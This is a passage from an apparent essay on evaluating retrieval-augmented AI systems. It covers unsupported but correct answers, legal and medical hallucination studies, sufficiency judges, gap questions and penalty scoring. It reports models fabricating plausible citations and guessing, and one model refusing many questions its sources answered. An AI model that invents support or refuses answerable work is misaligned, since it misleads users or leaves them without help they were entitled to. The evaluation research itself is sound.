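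The experts examined the honesty of Claude's 71 wrong answers in this test and sorted them into 25 fabrications, 41 justified refusals and 5 false refusals. A refusal was false if the retrieved text contained the answer. The experts did not examine the 190 right answers this way, so an answer that Claude made up counted as correct if it happened to be true.

Zhang and colleagues report that retrieval failure often caused more than half of the errors in the systems with retrieval. But when the search failed and the model chose the right option from memory, there was no error to classify, so these figures may understate how often the search failed.

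### Taking the options away

One remedy for the problems with options is answer matching, which removes them and compares a model's free-text answer with the key. There is a good case for using it to measure what a model can produce. Chandak and colleagues found that the rankings of several models changed when they switched to answer matching. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores fell by more than 20%. Evaluating 17 models this way cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options. The method needs questions that make sense without options and have a single correct answer. Filtering for these removed more than half of the questions in their data.

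However, answer matching would not distinguish A from B. If guesses never succeed in free text, both systems score 80, even though all of A's right answers have support and 40 of B's do not. The deeper fault is therefore that multiple-choice and short free-text tests both grade only the outcome. Multiple-choice options make the problem worse because they also let a system reach the right answer without support through recognition, elimination or a lucky guess.

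### Repairing the format

Fixes that only address guessing do not go far enough, because the options are only part of the problem. Balepur and colleagues recommend negative marking, as in school exams, where a wrong answer loses marks and the candidate may abstain. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, instead had models find the one incorrect sentence among a hundred Korean sentences, which cuts the chance of a lucky guess to 1%. They found that strong results with few options often weakened with a hundred.

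The two invented systems show what each fix would achieve. The last row assumes that both systems answer as before and never choose the new option.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, one mark for the right one | 85 | 85 |
| One hundred options | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Four options, a third of a mark off for each wrong one | 80 | 80 |
| Free text matched to a key | 80 | 80 |
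| A mark only if the option is right and the text supports it | 80 | 40 |
| An added option, "the sources do not say", correct whenever the text lacks the answer | 80 | 40 |

Only scoring rules that refer to the retrieved text distinguish between the systems. The simplest is to check whether the text supports the chosen option, which adds a second score alongside the original. An answer that came from memory still passes this check if the text happens to support it.

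The added option takes more care because its answer key has to depend on the retrieved text. If that text doesn't answer the tenant's question, "the sources do not say" is correct, even though "30 days" is true and is on the list. The key therefore changes whenever the search step changes. A system that retrieved nothing and always chose the new option would also get full marks, and an evaluator would have to report *h* beside the score to expose this problem.

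Models also don't reliably choose such an option when they should. Suzgun and colleagues added "insufficient information to answer" to questions containing a false premise. Four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions but only 19% to 70% on these. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but chose the correct option only 46% of the time.

Even a system that does well when a test lists refusal as an option may not do well in real use, where it has to write the refusal itself. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave models heavily corrupted inputs that called for a refusal. The models scored 57% to 72% when abstaining was a listed choice, but only 8% to 22% when they had to refuse in their own words.

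Balepur and colleagues also propose grading an explanation along with the choice. For a retrieval system, the explanation could quote the sentence that settles the question, and the tenant's assistant would have had none to quote. A grader has to check what the model cites, because models can easily produce plausible references. In the free-text responses that Bajwa and colleagues reviewed, DeepSeek R1 diagnosed four in five cases correctly, but an average of 5.2 of the 18.7 references it gave per case were unrelated to the case. A sound explanation also doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

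### The case for keeping it

Multiple choice is still useful for some purposes, such as comparing systems by accuracy. On 850 paired items, Suzgun and colleagues found 86.9% accuracy with options and 70% to 71% in free text, but the six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever of three model judges did the grading. The rankings did change in Chandak and colleagues' results, so the order won't always hold. Even when it does, it reflects only accuracy, so A and B would still tie.

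Chandak and colleagues themselves suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-text ones. A system might learn to get high scores from a model judge by giving vague answers or several answers at once. A high free-text score without a matching multiple-choice score would be a warning sign of this. Balepur and colleagues add that choosing among given answers is sometimes the real task, for example when a model has to compare other models' responses.

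Nguyen and colleagues have a more technical reason. They converted open questions into multiple choice in order to measure a retrieval system's uncertainty. In free text, it is unclear how to add up a model's confidence across all the wordings of one answer. With a fixed list, the model assigns each option *c* a probability *p*, and a method called conformal prediction can turn these probabilities into a set of options that probably contains the right one. In one of the two versions they used, the set for a question *x* is

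$$S(x) = \{\, c : 1 - p_c(x) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

The evaluator uses practice questions with known answers to set the threshold *q̂* so that the set includes the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If *q̂* were 0.7, the set would include every option with a probability of at least 0.3. An assistant that gave 0.55 to "30 days" and 0.35 to "21 days" would have both in its set. A larger set means more uncertainty. The chosen rate is guaranteed for any model, as long as the practice questions resemble the real ones.

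On questions about checking facts in dialogues, basic retrieval raised accuracy from 47% to 72% and shrank the average set from 2.55 options to 2.05. A free-text score would not have shown the change in set size. But you can't tell from a small set whether the model's confidence came from the documents or from memory. On the programming questions that Llama could mostly answer from memory, its sets were smallest, at 1.66 options, when it had no documents.

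Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by splitting the questions into those the model could answer without retrieval and those it could not. Two of the retrieval methods they tested did better on the first group and worse on the second, which suggests that these methods leave the model relying more on its memory. An evaluator can make this comparison on any existing multiple-choice test by running it once more without documents, but the comparison doesn't show whether the retrieved text supported a particular answer.

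## Why a right but unsupported answer matters in advice

A tenant who reads a correct but unsupported answer of "30 days" may come to no harm that day. The missing support does harm later, when the rule changes, when the landlord disputes the answer, or when the tenant acts on something else in it.

### Rules that change and rules that memory never held

If the legislature shortens the deadline to 21 days, an assistant that answers from memory may keep saying 30 even after the advice service has updated its documents. The tenant then waits nine days too long before complaining, and a landlord who asks the same question may return a deposit on day 28, thinking it is on time. The old answer will still get full marks on a multiple-choice test until someone corrects the key.

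Local rules cause the same problem even when the law hasn't changed, because a model may have learned the deadline that is common elsewhere. Public test questions tend to cover facts that many web pages repeat, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the model will get a county court's filing rules right.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study of research tools for lawyers, gives some idea of the size of the problem. It tested three commercial tools that use retrieval, and GPT-4 without documents, on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. The set included bar-exam problems with the options removed, points on which appeal courts disagree, and questions built on a false premise. Legal experts graded every response by hand. An extra grader regraded 48 responses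 and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. A response counted as accurate only if it was right and, with few exceptions, cited legal authority that applied.

The version that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025 has counts for each type of question, and three of the types bear directly on change and locality:

| Accurate responses | Well-established rules (20 questions) | Recently changed law (11) | Local court rules (10) |
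|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no documents | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Lexis+ AI | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Without searching documents, GPT-4 did well on settled rules and badly on law that a court had just changed. Magesh and colleagues warn that these groups are too small for precise comparisons, but the difference is in the expected direction. Lexis+ AI did much better on the new law. The other two tools also searched documents but did not, so retrieval can help a system handle new law but doesn't guarantee that it will. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers, which probably explains its score of zero on local rules.

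Any serious test should include recent, local and private questions, which can catch harmful wrong answers. But they don't replace measuring support, because someone has to write new questions every time a rule changes, and the operator finds out about a failure only afterwards. Measuring support can warn the operator earlier, by finding answers that are right but unsupported.

The critic can also point to the old leaflet, which supported a deadline that was no longer the law. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval has changed the typical error of legal AI from inventing documents to citing real ones that are out of date or incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from STARA, a research tool that searches statutes. STARA reported that Michigan "uses a weekly wage method" for unemployment benefits and quoted the section.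 The quoted sentence is still in the code as history, but it covers only benefit years that began before October 2000.

### Private rules: a financial chatbot in service

A model's memory is least useful for private rules, such as the fee a particular bank charges for closing a certain kind of account early. For this reason, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the strict view in *K-FinHallu*, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect hallucinations in conversations about Korean finance. They count an answer as a hallucination if the retrieved passages and the earlier conversation do not support it, even if it is true. They argue that financial information goes out of date quickly and that conclusions should come from authoritative evidence.

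They also report that human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers from a financial chatbot already in service and flagged 960 for errors, including outdated reference documents and badly handled attacks on the prompt. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the other flagged answers contained the same share of hallucinations, about 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinations.

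| Confirmed hallucinations in the deployed service | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added details or opinions that the passages do not support | 82 | 36.6% |
| Answered although the passages lacked the answer | 65 | 29.0% |
| Contradicted the passages or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20.1% |
| Did not address the question | 21 | 9.4% |
| Refused although the passages held the answer | 11 | 4.9% |

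The first two rows make up almost two-thirds of the cases, so answering without evidence was a more common failure in this service than misreading it. On the same assumption, these two rows account for roughly one in seven of all the chatbot's answers. Cho and colleagues do not report how many of these were true. Some may have been, and the assessors may also have let through true additions that they recognized, which would make the unsupported share even higher.

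### A source to check, contest or rely on

Suppose the tenant asks for the deposit back on day 31 and the landlord replies that the law allows 60 days. The tenant is right about the deadline but can't make the landlord accept this without the section of the housing code to quote.

Lawyers face a stricter standard because courts expect authority for each proposition. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if it rests on an authority that supports it, has the right status, and applies to the relevant place, date, court and stage of the case. On this view, a true statement of law that cites the wrong case is still a failure.

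Magesh and colleagues built their grading around this problem, labeling each right response grounded, ungrounded or misgrounded. One example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is grounded. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded, and "yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. Support from the retrieved text is neither enough nor required for a response to be grounded. If the search step returns a case from the wrong state and the tool reports it accurately, the response is misgrounded. GPT-4 could give a grounded response with no retrieved text by citing the right case from memory.

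For their headline results they merged the labels into three groups:

| | Accurate: right, with valid authority | Hallucinated: wrong, or right but misgrounded | Incomplete: refused, or right but ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 43% | 8% |

The first column contains only right answers. The other two mix right but unsupported answers with false statements in one and refusals in the other. The graders recorded the labels separately, but the published totals combine them. The often-quoted range of 17% to 33% is therefore neither an error rate nor a rate of unsupported answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), for example, cites the study as finding erroneous outputs on about one query in six, although some of those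 outputs may have stated the law correctly but cited the wrong authority.

Magesh and colleagues set out to test claims such as LexisNexis's advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and their figures were enough to do that. The LexisNexis claim was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider a misgrounded citation, which doesn't support the claim it is attached to, potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because to detect it a reader has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim. In one example, the research tool Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. It answered yes and cited an article stating that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on such people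 possessing guns. The answer was wrong in the spring of 2024. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling that June, so the same answer would now be right, even though the cited article would still contradict it.

### Do people open the sources?

A source protects only people who read it, and plenty of evidence shows that people do not. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In one case in October 2026, a person who had written several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that users cannot verify an answer just because its source is available. A citation can make an answer look well founded even when judging it would take substantial legal analysis. A linked statute may do little more than reassure a tenant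 without legal training.

Software does not yet remove the burden of checking citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, running as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 55.0%. If both figures cover the same cases, about three in five of its warnings were false. *Who Checks the Citations?* also points out that checking is harder for people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases, a group that would include most tenants.

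All this weakens the argument that citations make answers easier to check, but doesn't defeat it. The best evidence for it comes from a newer test of legal tools. Afane and colleagues used 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states, with an answer key that government attorneys had spent months compiling. STARA, one of the tools, scored 83%. In 181 cases it answered yes where the key's answer was no. It cited a statute each time, so the researchers could look each one up, and they found that in 135 cases STARA was right and the attorneys had missed the provision. With those corrections, its accuracy rose to 92%. Had STARA answered only "yes", those 135 answers would still be counted as errors. The cases in which STARA found nothing were harder to review because there was no citation to follow.

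The commercial tools did worse in the same test. Westlaw AI scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Afane and colleagues did not correct the two tools' scores for gaps in the answer key, though a sample of Westlaw AI's apparent false alarms suggests that correction would change little. Westlaw AI often cited provisions that shared keywords with the question but dealt with something else. On 24 questions about which workers a state excludes from coverage, it answered yes every time and got 17 right (71%), but that score is no reason to believe that it had found the relevant provision for any of them.

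Surveying fifty states is a different task from answering one lawyer's question, so these results do not update the 2024 figures, which have aged. LLRX (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, cautions that the Stanford study predates both Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and CoCounsel, which Westlaw's owner released that August. The problem persists in these newer products. Afane and colleagues ran their Lexis+ AI test in Protégé, and beSpacific (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

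### True conclusions with false reasons

The assistant gave the tenant the correct deadline but also said, falsely, that a late landlord owes double. That claim may decide what the tenant does next. A tenant who believes it might turn down a reasonable offer, or pay a court fee to sue for money that no law provides. In medicine, a correct diagnosis with a false explanation can lead a patient to stop the wrong drug. Models trained only to get the answer right may learn to invent such explanations.

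*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) shows how often mostly true answers contain something false. In the study, 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgments about 800 responses. The responses came from GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half of the questions came from real patients and half imitated the US medical licensing exam.

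The search step returned sixteen passages per question, but only 22% of them were relevant, meaning that they supported at least one essential point of the expert answer. For 31% of the questions, none of the sixteen was relevant. The models also selected poorly from the passages they received. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and Llama about a quarter, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

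| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Responses covering every essential point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential points covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

With retrieval, well over 90% of GPT-4o's cited statements were true, but only about 62% of its responses were free of false statements. A long response has many places where a model can make a mistake. The experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true, so the differences between settings are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

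If a false reason is simply a false claim, grading every claim for truth would catch it, and support would not matter. This objection is stronger than the ones to the other two arguments, but missing support is still a sign of where false claims are likely to be. Llama's statements were true 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when they cited an irrelevant one, so the error rate more than doubled. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Some of this gap may arise because questions with few relevant passages are harder. The signal is weak for GPT-4o, the stronger model, and a user who threw out all its statements with irrelevant citations would lose about twenty true ones for each false one.

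### The case for answering from memory

That last figure also supports the opposing view, that users come for answers and true additions help them. Readers often welcome the benign additions that Bao and colleagues found in summaries, and the medical data suggest that leaving out true additions would remove much more than optional detail.

The retrieved passages supported only 33% of the essential points in the expert answers. With those passages in its prompt, GPT-4o stated 62% of the points that none of them supported, or about 42% of all essential points (0.67 × 0.62). It also stated supported points amounting to between 20% and 24% of the total. So roughly two-thirds of the essential content in GPT-4o's answers was right but unsupported. This calculation is rough because it treats averages over questions as averages over points, but an error of a few percentage points would not change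 the conclusion. A rule that deleted every unsupported statement would have removed most of the essential information these answers gave patients.

Better retrieval would reduce that loss. Kim, Sohn and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, which raised Llama's accuracy on one set of medical exam questions 12 points above its score without retrieval. But they measured accuracy by the option chosen, so the gain does not show how much of the content was supported.

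Refusing also has drawbacks, and systems do not always refuse the right questions. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 404 questions from their benchmark. GPT-4o refused 186 times although the passages held the answer, while Gemini did so only 3 times. However, Gemini answered 44 times when the evidence was missing, and GPT-4o did so 14 times. An operator who chose GPT-4o for its caution would have needlessly left nearly half of these questions unanswered.

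Caution also does not guarantee reliability. In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each produced 34 hallucinated responses, but Lexis+ AI gave 131 accurate responses while Ask Practical Law AI gave only 40, because so many of its responses were incomplete. A tenant who gets no answer may also let the deadline pass or turn to a general chatbot that searches no documents.

### Which kinds of advice call for support

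The strict view is strongest where an authority sets the rule for a particular place and date, and where someone may have to prove what the rule is. Examples include filing deadlines, benefit entitlements, tax thresholds, the terms of a bank account and anything a lawyer will sign. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. An answer without a source leaves lawyers to do all of that checking themselves.

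The case for answering from memory is strongest for general knowledge that changes slowly and that nobody will have to prove. When the search step returns the wrong pages, a refusal does little for a patient who asks what high blood pressure does to the kidneys, or a customer who asks what compound interest is. In an emergency, delay can be worse than a missing citation, and an assistant should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance whatever the retrieved passages contain.

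Every profession has some questions that can be answered from general knowledge and others that need a current source, and a single answer often involves both. How a class of drugs works is textbook knowledge, but the dose for a child with kidney disease should come from the current guideline. Newly approved drugs are a clear case for requiring a source. Kim, Sohn and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading models did consistently poorly on questions about them.

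When the two views conflict, the assistant can keep the correct detail and mark it as unsupported. It could tell the tenant that the passages it found give no deadline, that the limit is often 30 days, and that the exact limit is in the housing code. The tenant can then plan around that figure and knows to check it before writing to the landlord. Some users will ignore the warning. The label also has to come from a check against the retrieved text, since a model may be wrong about where it got a figure. If the tenant would lose the deposit by missing the deadline, even a marked guess may be too risky, and the assistant would do better to give the phone number of someone who can read the code.

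## Checking whether the sources contain the answer

An assistant can mark "30 days" as unsupported only if a check shows that the passage gives no deadline. Some tests do this by checking the sources before the answer. These tests take fairly little work because nobody has to break the answer into claims, but the hard part is finding out what the sources contained.

### Judging the retrieved text by itself

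*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. Later tests build on this definition. Applying it doesn't require the right answer, so a judge can use it on live questions that have no answer key.

This standard differs from the "According to this passage" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which starts from a particular answer. The passage about deposit disputes is insufficient for a question about the deadline, whatever the assistant replies. The old leaflet is sufficient, although its 21-day deadline is out of date. The standard is also fairly strict about inference. A text stating that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because he could live in Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to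 Marseille.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that must be settled to reach an answer, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer each one and label the text 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. On 115 question-and-text pairs that people had labeled, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time with a worked example in the prompt and 87% without one. Searching the text for the wording of the correct answer matched the human labels 81% of the time, but that method needs an answer key.

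They then ran the judge over three public question sets. When the text was insufficient, the larger models still answered correctly in roughly 35% to 62% of cases. The top figure comes from GPT-4o on MuSiQue, a set whose questions require combining several facts. The judge labeled the retrieved text insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions. GPT-4o got about 61% of those right, which is 34% of all the questions, and 83% of the rest, which is another 37%. Its accuracy was therefore about 71%, and nearly half of its right answers came with text the judge labeled insufficient.

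Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of these answers, but not all. Their eight explanations also include mistakes by the judge, ambiguous questions that the model happened to read correctly, and texts that held only part of the answer, leaving the model to fill in the rest. Two of the eight amount to guessing, on yes/no questions and on questions with only a few possible answers.

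The rate was much lower on the hand-labeled pairs. People had marked 52 of the 115 texts as insufficient, and five models answered 8% to 23% of those questions correctly. These questions were deliberately hard, so the models may have remembered fewer of the answers. The automatic judge may also have labeled some sufficient texts in the larger sets as insufficient, which would have raised the rate there.

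These models are now two years old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the judging method is still in use. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) put it through a harder test, using pairs of sufficient and insufficient cases that were hard to tell apart on the surface. For the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born, both texts name the director, but one gives his year of birth and the other mentions an award. A frontier model given the judging question from *Sufficient Context* ranked the sufficient case higher in about 78% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 93%, which measured agreement on single labels, but it suggests that the judge makes more mistakes when the insufficient text is a near miss. Near misses are common in retrieval because the search step selects text that resembles the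 question.

Chen and colleagues also show how a careless test can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In one existing test set, sufficient cases usually had a different number of passages from insufficient ones, so a program that only counted passages correctly ranked 89% of pairs containing one case of each kind.

Two weaknesses remain even with a perfect judge. First, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that a yes/no label cannot describe a question that the text partly covers. If the tenant asks how long the landlord has and where to complain, the dispute passage answers only the second part. Second, the text can be sufficient but wrong. If the search step returns the old leaflet but the assistant ignores it and answers "30 days" from memory, the leaflet contradicts the answer. The test still counts a success, because the text is sufficient and the answer is right.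 Searching the text for the correct answer would have caught this.

### Fifty-nine questions about medical guidelines

*RAG-X*, the medical framework that Sivakumar and colleagues published in March 2026, does search for the correct answer. Its software first looks for the answer's exact wording in each retrieved passage. If that fails, it looks for a passage that contains at least 80% of the answer's words. If that also fails, it looks for a passage with a sentence whose vector is close enough to the answer's. A question counts as a hit if any of these steps succeeds.

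A model judge separately gives each response an adherence score between 0 and 1 for how well the retrieved text backs it. A score of at least 0.7 counts as high. Combining the two results produces four categories, shown here for the best system on 59 questions:

| | High adherence score | Low adherence score |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains the answer | Effective use: 29 (49.2%) | Information blindness: 5 (8.5%) |
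| The text does not contain the answer | Lucky guess: 20 (33.9%) | Correct rejection: 5 (8.5%) |

The questions, which were not multiple choice, asked the system to extract information from 11 guidelines on preventive care. The system used Llama 3.1 8B and answered 71% of the questions correctly, but the retrieved text contained the answer to only 57.6%.

Sivakumar and colleagues present the difference, about 14 percentage points, as the gap between apparent success and success based on evidence. It is really the smallest that gap could be. In whole questions, the system had 42 right answers and 34 hits. The bounds worked out earlier for multiple-choice scores apply here too, with *U* as the number of right answers whose retrieved text lacked the answer:

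$$42 - 34 = 8 \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min(42,\; 59 - 34) = 25$$

Between 8 and 25 of the right answers therefore had no support in the retrieved text, which is 14% to 42% of all the questions.

The 20 "lucky guesses" may include wrong answers. Sivakumar and colleagues describe the category as correct responses, but the software assigns responses to it by adherence score without checking whether they are correct. The "effective use" and "lucky guesses" categories together contain 49 responses (83.1%), but only 42 responses were right overall. At least seven of the 49 were therefore wrong, and the published figures do not show which of the two categories they were in. If all 42 right answers are among the 49, between 13 and 20 of the lucky guesses were right. If some right answers had low adherence scores, the number could be as low as three.

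The category is odd because a high adherence score is supposed to mean that the text supports the response, yet the software found no answer in the text for these questions. The judge may have overestimated how much the text supported the response. Or the text may have given the answer in words that the software failed to match, in which case the response was not a guess. The software could also find a match when the answer is missing, since a sentence with a 21-day limit might have a vector close enough to that of a 30-day answer. With only 59 questions, a person could read every case to check.

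Without any documents, the same model answered 35% of the questions correctly, so its memory quite plausibly supplied some of the eight or more answers. But each question counts for 1.7 percentage points, so a few matching errors would change the result noticeably.

### Questions the collection cannot answer

An evaluator can avoid inspecting every retrieved passage by asking knowledge-gap questions, also called canaries, whose answers are nowhere in the document collection. No search of the collection can find support for an answer, so a system that is supposed to rely on its documents should decline to give one.

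*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial products. The researchers wrote 1,000 short factual questions, collected one web document for each, and uploaded the same 1,000 documents to every product. For 18 of the questions, the document did not state the answer. The researchers had not planned these gaps, but they kept them as a test. They asked every question three times, so each product had 54 trials in which the document lacked the answer.

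| Product | Gap trials answered | Of those, factually right | Accuracy on all questions | Declined, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 86.6% | 11.1% |

The Gemini product had the highest accuracy and answered all but one of the gap trials. In 33 of the gap trials (61%), its answer was right but unsupported, and an ordinary accuracy score gave it full credit. Its other 20 answers in these trials were wrong, so answering nearly every gap trial both raised its accuracy score and produced false answers.

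All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, the company whose product answered the fewest gap trials. They disclose this and have released their logs, and their product came last of the three on their overall score. They also acknowledge that its lead over OpenAI's product on gap questions means little, since the difference is three questions versus four, out of 18. The difference from Gemini is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. If anything, the set-up favored Gemini, because its prompt and OpenAI's told the model to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while the CustomGPT.ai product never received that instruction. But the Gemini product ran a smaller Flash model with minimal reasoning, so the result applies to one configuration from the summer of 2026, not to Google's models in general.

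The collection may also contain some of the answers it is supposed to lack. According to do Rosario and colleagues, no document gives the answers, but the check they describe in detail covers only the one document gathered for each question. If another of the 1,000 documents mentions the fact, an answer they counted as unsupported was supported.

Gap questions also measure something narrower than the overall share of right but unsupported answers. The 61% is how often Gemini answered correctly when the collection lacked the answer, while the overall share also depends on how often the collection lacks it. Gap questions made up 1.8% of this test, and Gemini's 33 right answers to them were only 1.1% of its 3,000 responses. Gap questions also don't cover cases in which the housing code is in the collection but the search step misses it. To catch those, an evaluator still has to look at the retrieved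 text.

A gap question can reveal a right but unsupported answer only if the model can produce the answer without the documents. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) ruled out memory as far as possible by writing 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the document collection's cut-off date. They also checked the models' training dates. Copper horse armor gives 4 points of protection, but when asked about it, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give none, and another made up a figure of 8. An advice service would want both questions like these, which test whether a system admits that it doesn't know, and questions like the 18 accidental gaps, which mostly concerned older public facts that a model might well remember.

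In this test, a single search raised the rate of correct refusals in 38 of 40 configurations compared with no documents. Each configuration was a model with its reasoning mode on or off. Letting the model search up to two more times lowered the rate again in 30 of them. Joren and colleagues had found that models decline less often with documents than without, but they counted refusals across all questions, including the many that the model could answer using the documents. Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that were unanswerable from the collection.

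Evaluators can create gaps in the sources by deleting documents. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three sets and counted the right answers that still appeared as "gold leaks". On average, the ordinary system refused 76.7% of the questions and got 12.8% wrong. If every response was a refusal, an error or a leak, about 10.5% were leaks. A system with a different search method refused 82.8% and got 8.3% wrong, which leaves about 8.9% as leaks on the same assumption. The second system therefore had about a third fewer wrong answers than the first, but only about 15% fewer leaks.

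### Penalties for wrong answers

Do Rosario and colleagues also changed the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and a refusal scores 0. A system that has probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

points from answering. This is more than the 0 points for declining only if *p* is above 0.8, so the rule rewards a system for answering when it is at least 80% sure and for declining otherwise.

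The idea comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that the reward for guessing is not peculiar to multiple choice: of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A threshold of 80% gives a penalty of 4, and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

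Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold, as an exam paper states its marking rules. Do Rosario and colleagues wanted to measure how the products behave as sold, so they did not mention the penalty in the prompt. That is a reasonable test for a buyer, but a low score may reflect a different level of caution rather than poor estimates of whether an answer is correct.

A penalty for errors does nothing about right but unsupported answers, which still earn their point. The researchers therefore added a second rule: any answer to a gap question loses 4 points, even if it is true. Both rules are needed to reproduce the OpenAI product's score. It answered 94.8% of questions correctly and declined 3.3%, which leaves 1.9% wrong. Six of its 3,000 responses were right answers to gap questions, and each of these costs 5 points, because +1 becomes −4:

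$$0.948 - 4 \times 0.019 - 5 \times \frac{6}{3000} = 0.948 - 0.076 - 0.010 = 0.862$$

The same calculation gives 0.793 for Gemini, which loses 0.055 for its 33 right answers to gap questions. The CustomGPT.ai product scored 0.767. OpenAI ranks first under this calculation, although Gemini led on plain accuracy.

The penalty determines how much of that reversal is due to the gap questions. At 4 points per error, OpenAI would lead Gemini by about 0.872 to 0.848 even without the second rule, because Gemini made more mistakes. At 1 point per error, Gemini would lead by 0.938 to 0.929 without the rule, but OpenAI leads by 0.925 to 0.916 with it. The differences are small, and even at 4 points the gap between these two products narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

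A tenants' advice service could base the penalty on how much worse it is to give a tenant a wrong deadline than no deadline. It would still do better to publish the number of gap questions the system answered beside the score, because readers can't tell from the total whether the system lost points for wrong answers or for correct but unsupported ones.

### Withholding the documents, and questions that defeat memory

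The easiest check is the no-documents baseline, which means running the same test without retrieval. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), testing GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three sets of questions that require combining facts. Without documents, the models answered 31% to 82% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the set.

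The three sets are therefore weak tests of retrieval, so the researchers built a program, SeedRG, to write replacement questions. It takes an existing question with its documents and maps the chain of facts that leads to the answer. It then replaces each name in the question, answer and documents with an unfamiliar one of the same type. A question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony. The program checks that the chain of facts has the same structure as before. Finally, it asks a model the new question three times without documents and discards the question if any reply is correct.

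On the new questions, accuracy without documents fell to between 1% and 17%. The abstract reports a reduction of at least 78%, but for Claude on one set it was about two-thirds, from 38.6% to 12.9%. The highest remaining scores were on QASC, which is multiple choice, so some of those correct answers were presumably guesses.

The change made differences between retrieval systems visible. These are GPT-5's results on HotpotQA, one of the three sets:

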